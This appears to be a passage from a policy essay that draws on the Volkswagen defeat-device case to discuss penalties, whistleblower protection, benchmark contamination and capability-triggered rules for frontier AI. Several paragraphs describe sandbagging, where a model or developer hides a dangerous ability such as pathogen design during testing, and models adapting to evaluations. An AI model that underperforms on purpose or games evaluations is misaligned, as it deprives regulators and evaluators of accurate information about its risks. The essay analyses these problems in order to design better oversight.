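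*Penalties* have to be large compared with the profit from cheating. In 2016, American law allowed fines of up to $37,500 for each car with a defeat device, or about $18 billion for the roughly 482,000 cars in the EPA's first notice. The EU left penalties to its member states, and by January 2016 only 18 of the 28 had given the Commission even cursory information about them. California's limit of $1 million for an AI developer that violates its own safety framework is small next to the revenue from a frontier model. A fine based on turnover, as in the EU, is more likely to deter a large company. But no fine will deter a model whose behaviour nobody intended, and very large fines can discourage a developer from looking for problems. The rule should therefore reduce fines for companies that find and report a misleading result themselves.

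Fines also depend on somebody finding the violation, and *whistleblowers* may know things that a test can't show, such as an abandoned set-up that scored much higher. Volkswagen sold cars with the software for about seven years, and outside testers, not employees, exposed it. The preamble to Euro 7 now calls for simple ways to submit substantiated complaints, which authorities should consider when they choose which cars to check. An AI rule should let staff report directly to the authority, protect them from dismissal and override any confidentiality agreement that would stop them from reporting. This would help employees report a special version of a model or a suppressed result, but they can't report an ability that no one has seen.

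### Whether better tests can solve the problem

In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco argue that stricter tests can reduce gaming but never eliminate it. Developers compete on benchmark scores, train their models to improve them and sometimes mix test questions into the training data. OpenAI disclosed that it had done this by accident with several benchmarks for GPT-4. Gasser and colleagues add that a model can adapt to a test without any human understanding the test or planning the adaptation. They therefore think that every measure will lose its value in time, and that regulators who only replace tests that no longer work will always be behind.

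One proposal is for an oversight body whose main job would be to check whether the tests still work. It would watch for scores that suddenly reach the maximum, leading models that become hard to tell apart, and benchmark gains that don't appear in real use. It would use several measures that constrain one another instead of a single combined score, and every major evaluation framework would expire unless somebody showed it was still valid.

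The NEDC became less informative for years while its procedure stayed almost the same, and the gap between WLTP results and real driving is slowly growing too. But switching to the WLTP removed most of the NEDC's error, so a test that will eventually become less informative can still do a great deal of good if the regulator replaces it in time.

Gasser and colleagues also overstate how directly models adapt. They write that models incorporate the lessons of an evaluation "while they are being evaluated", but running a test doesn't normally change a model's parameters. For the model to adapt, the developer has to use the questions or results in later training. A rule can prevent this by keeping the tasks secret and forbidding the developer to store them. The Code of Practice already forbids developers to store outside evaluators' inputs without the evaluators' agreement. A model can still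 learn in general what tests look like, so the sandbagging problem remains.

Competition for high benchmark scores does less harm to a rule triggered by measured capability than to a leaderboard. If training on test questions inflates a model's score, the likely result is an unnecessary safeguard, and the developer can ask for a test with new questions. Companies that want to sell capable models also have little reason to make them worse at useful work. But a developer could suppress a narrow ability with few paying customers, such as designing a pathogen, during a test without hurting its sales. Testers should therefore put the most effort into fine-tuning checks for such abilities.

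Gasser and colleagues would rather specify how oversight bodies reach decisions than fix a number in advance. That suits broad questions, such as how a social media platform affects its users. But a capability trigger has to produce an answer on the day a developer wants to release a model, and the developer couldn't predict that answer if a review panel had no threshold. Their proposals for several measures and an expiry date fit a trigger well. The safeguards could apply if a model reaches the threshold on any of three different tests, so that gaming one test wouldn't be enough to avoid them, though the authority would have to allow for more false alarms. Each test could also expire after two years unless the authority shows that the test's scores still match what outside researchers and ordinary users get from the same models.
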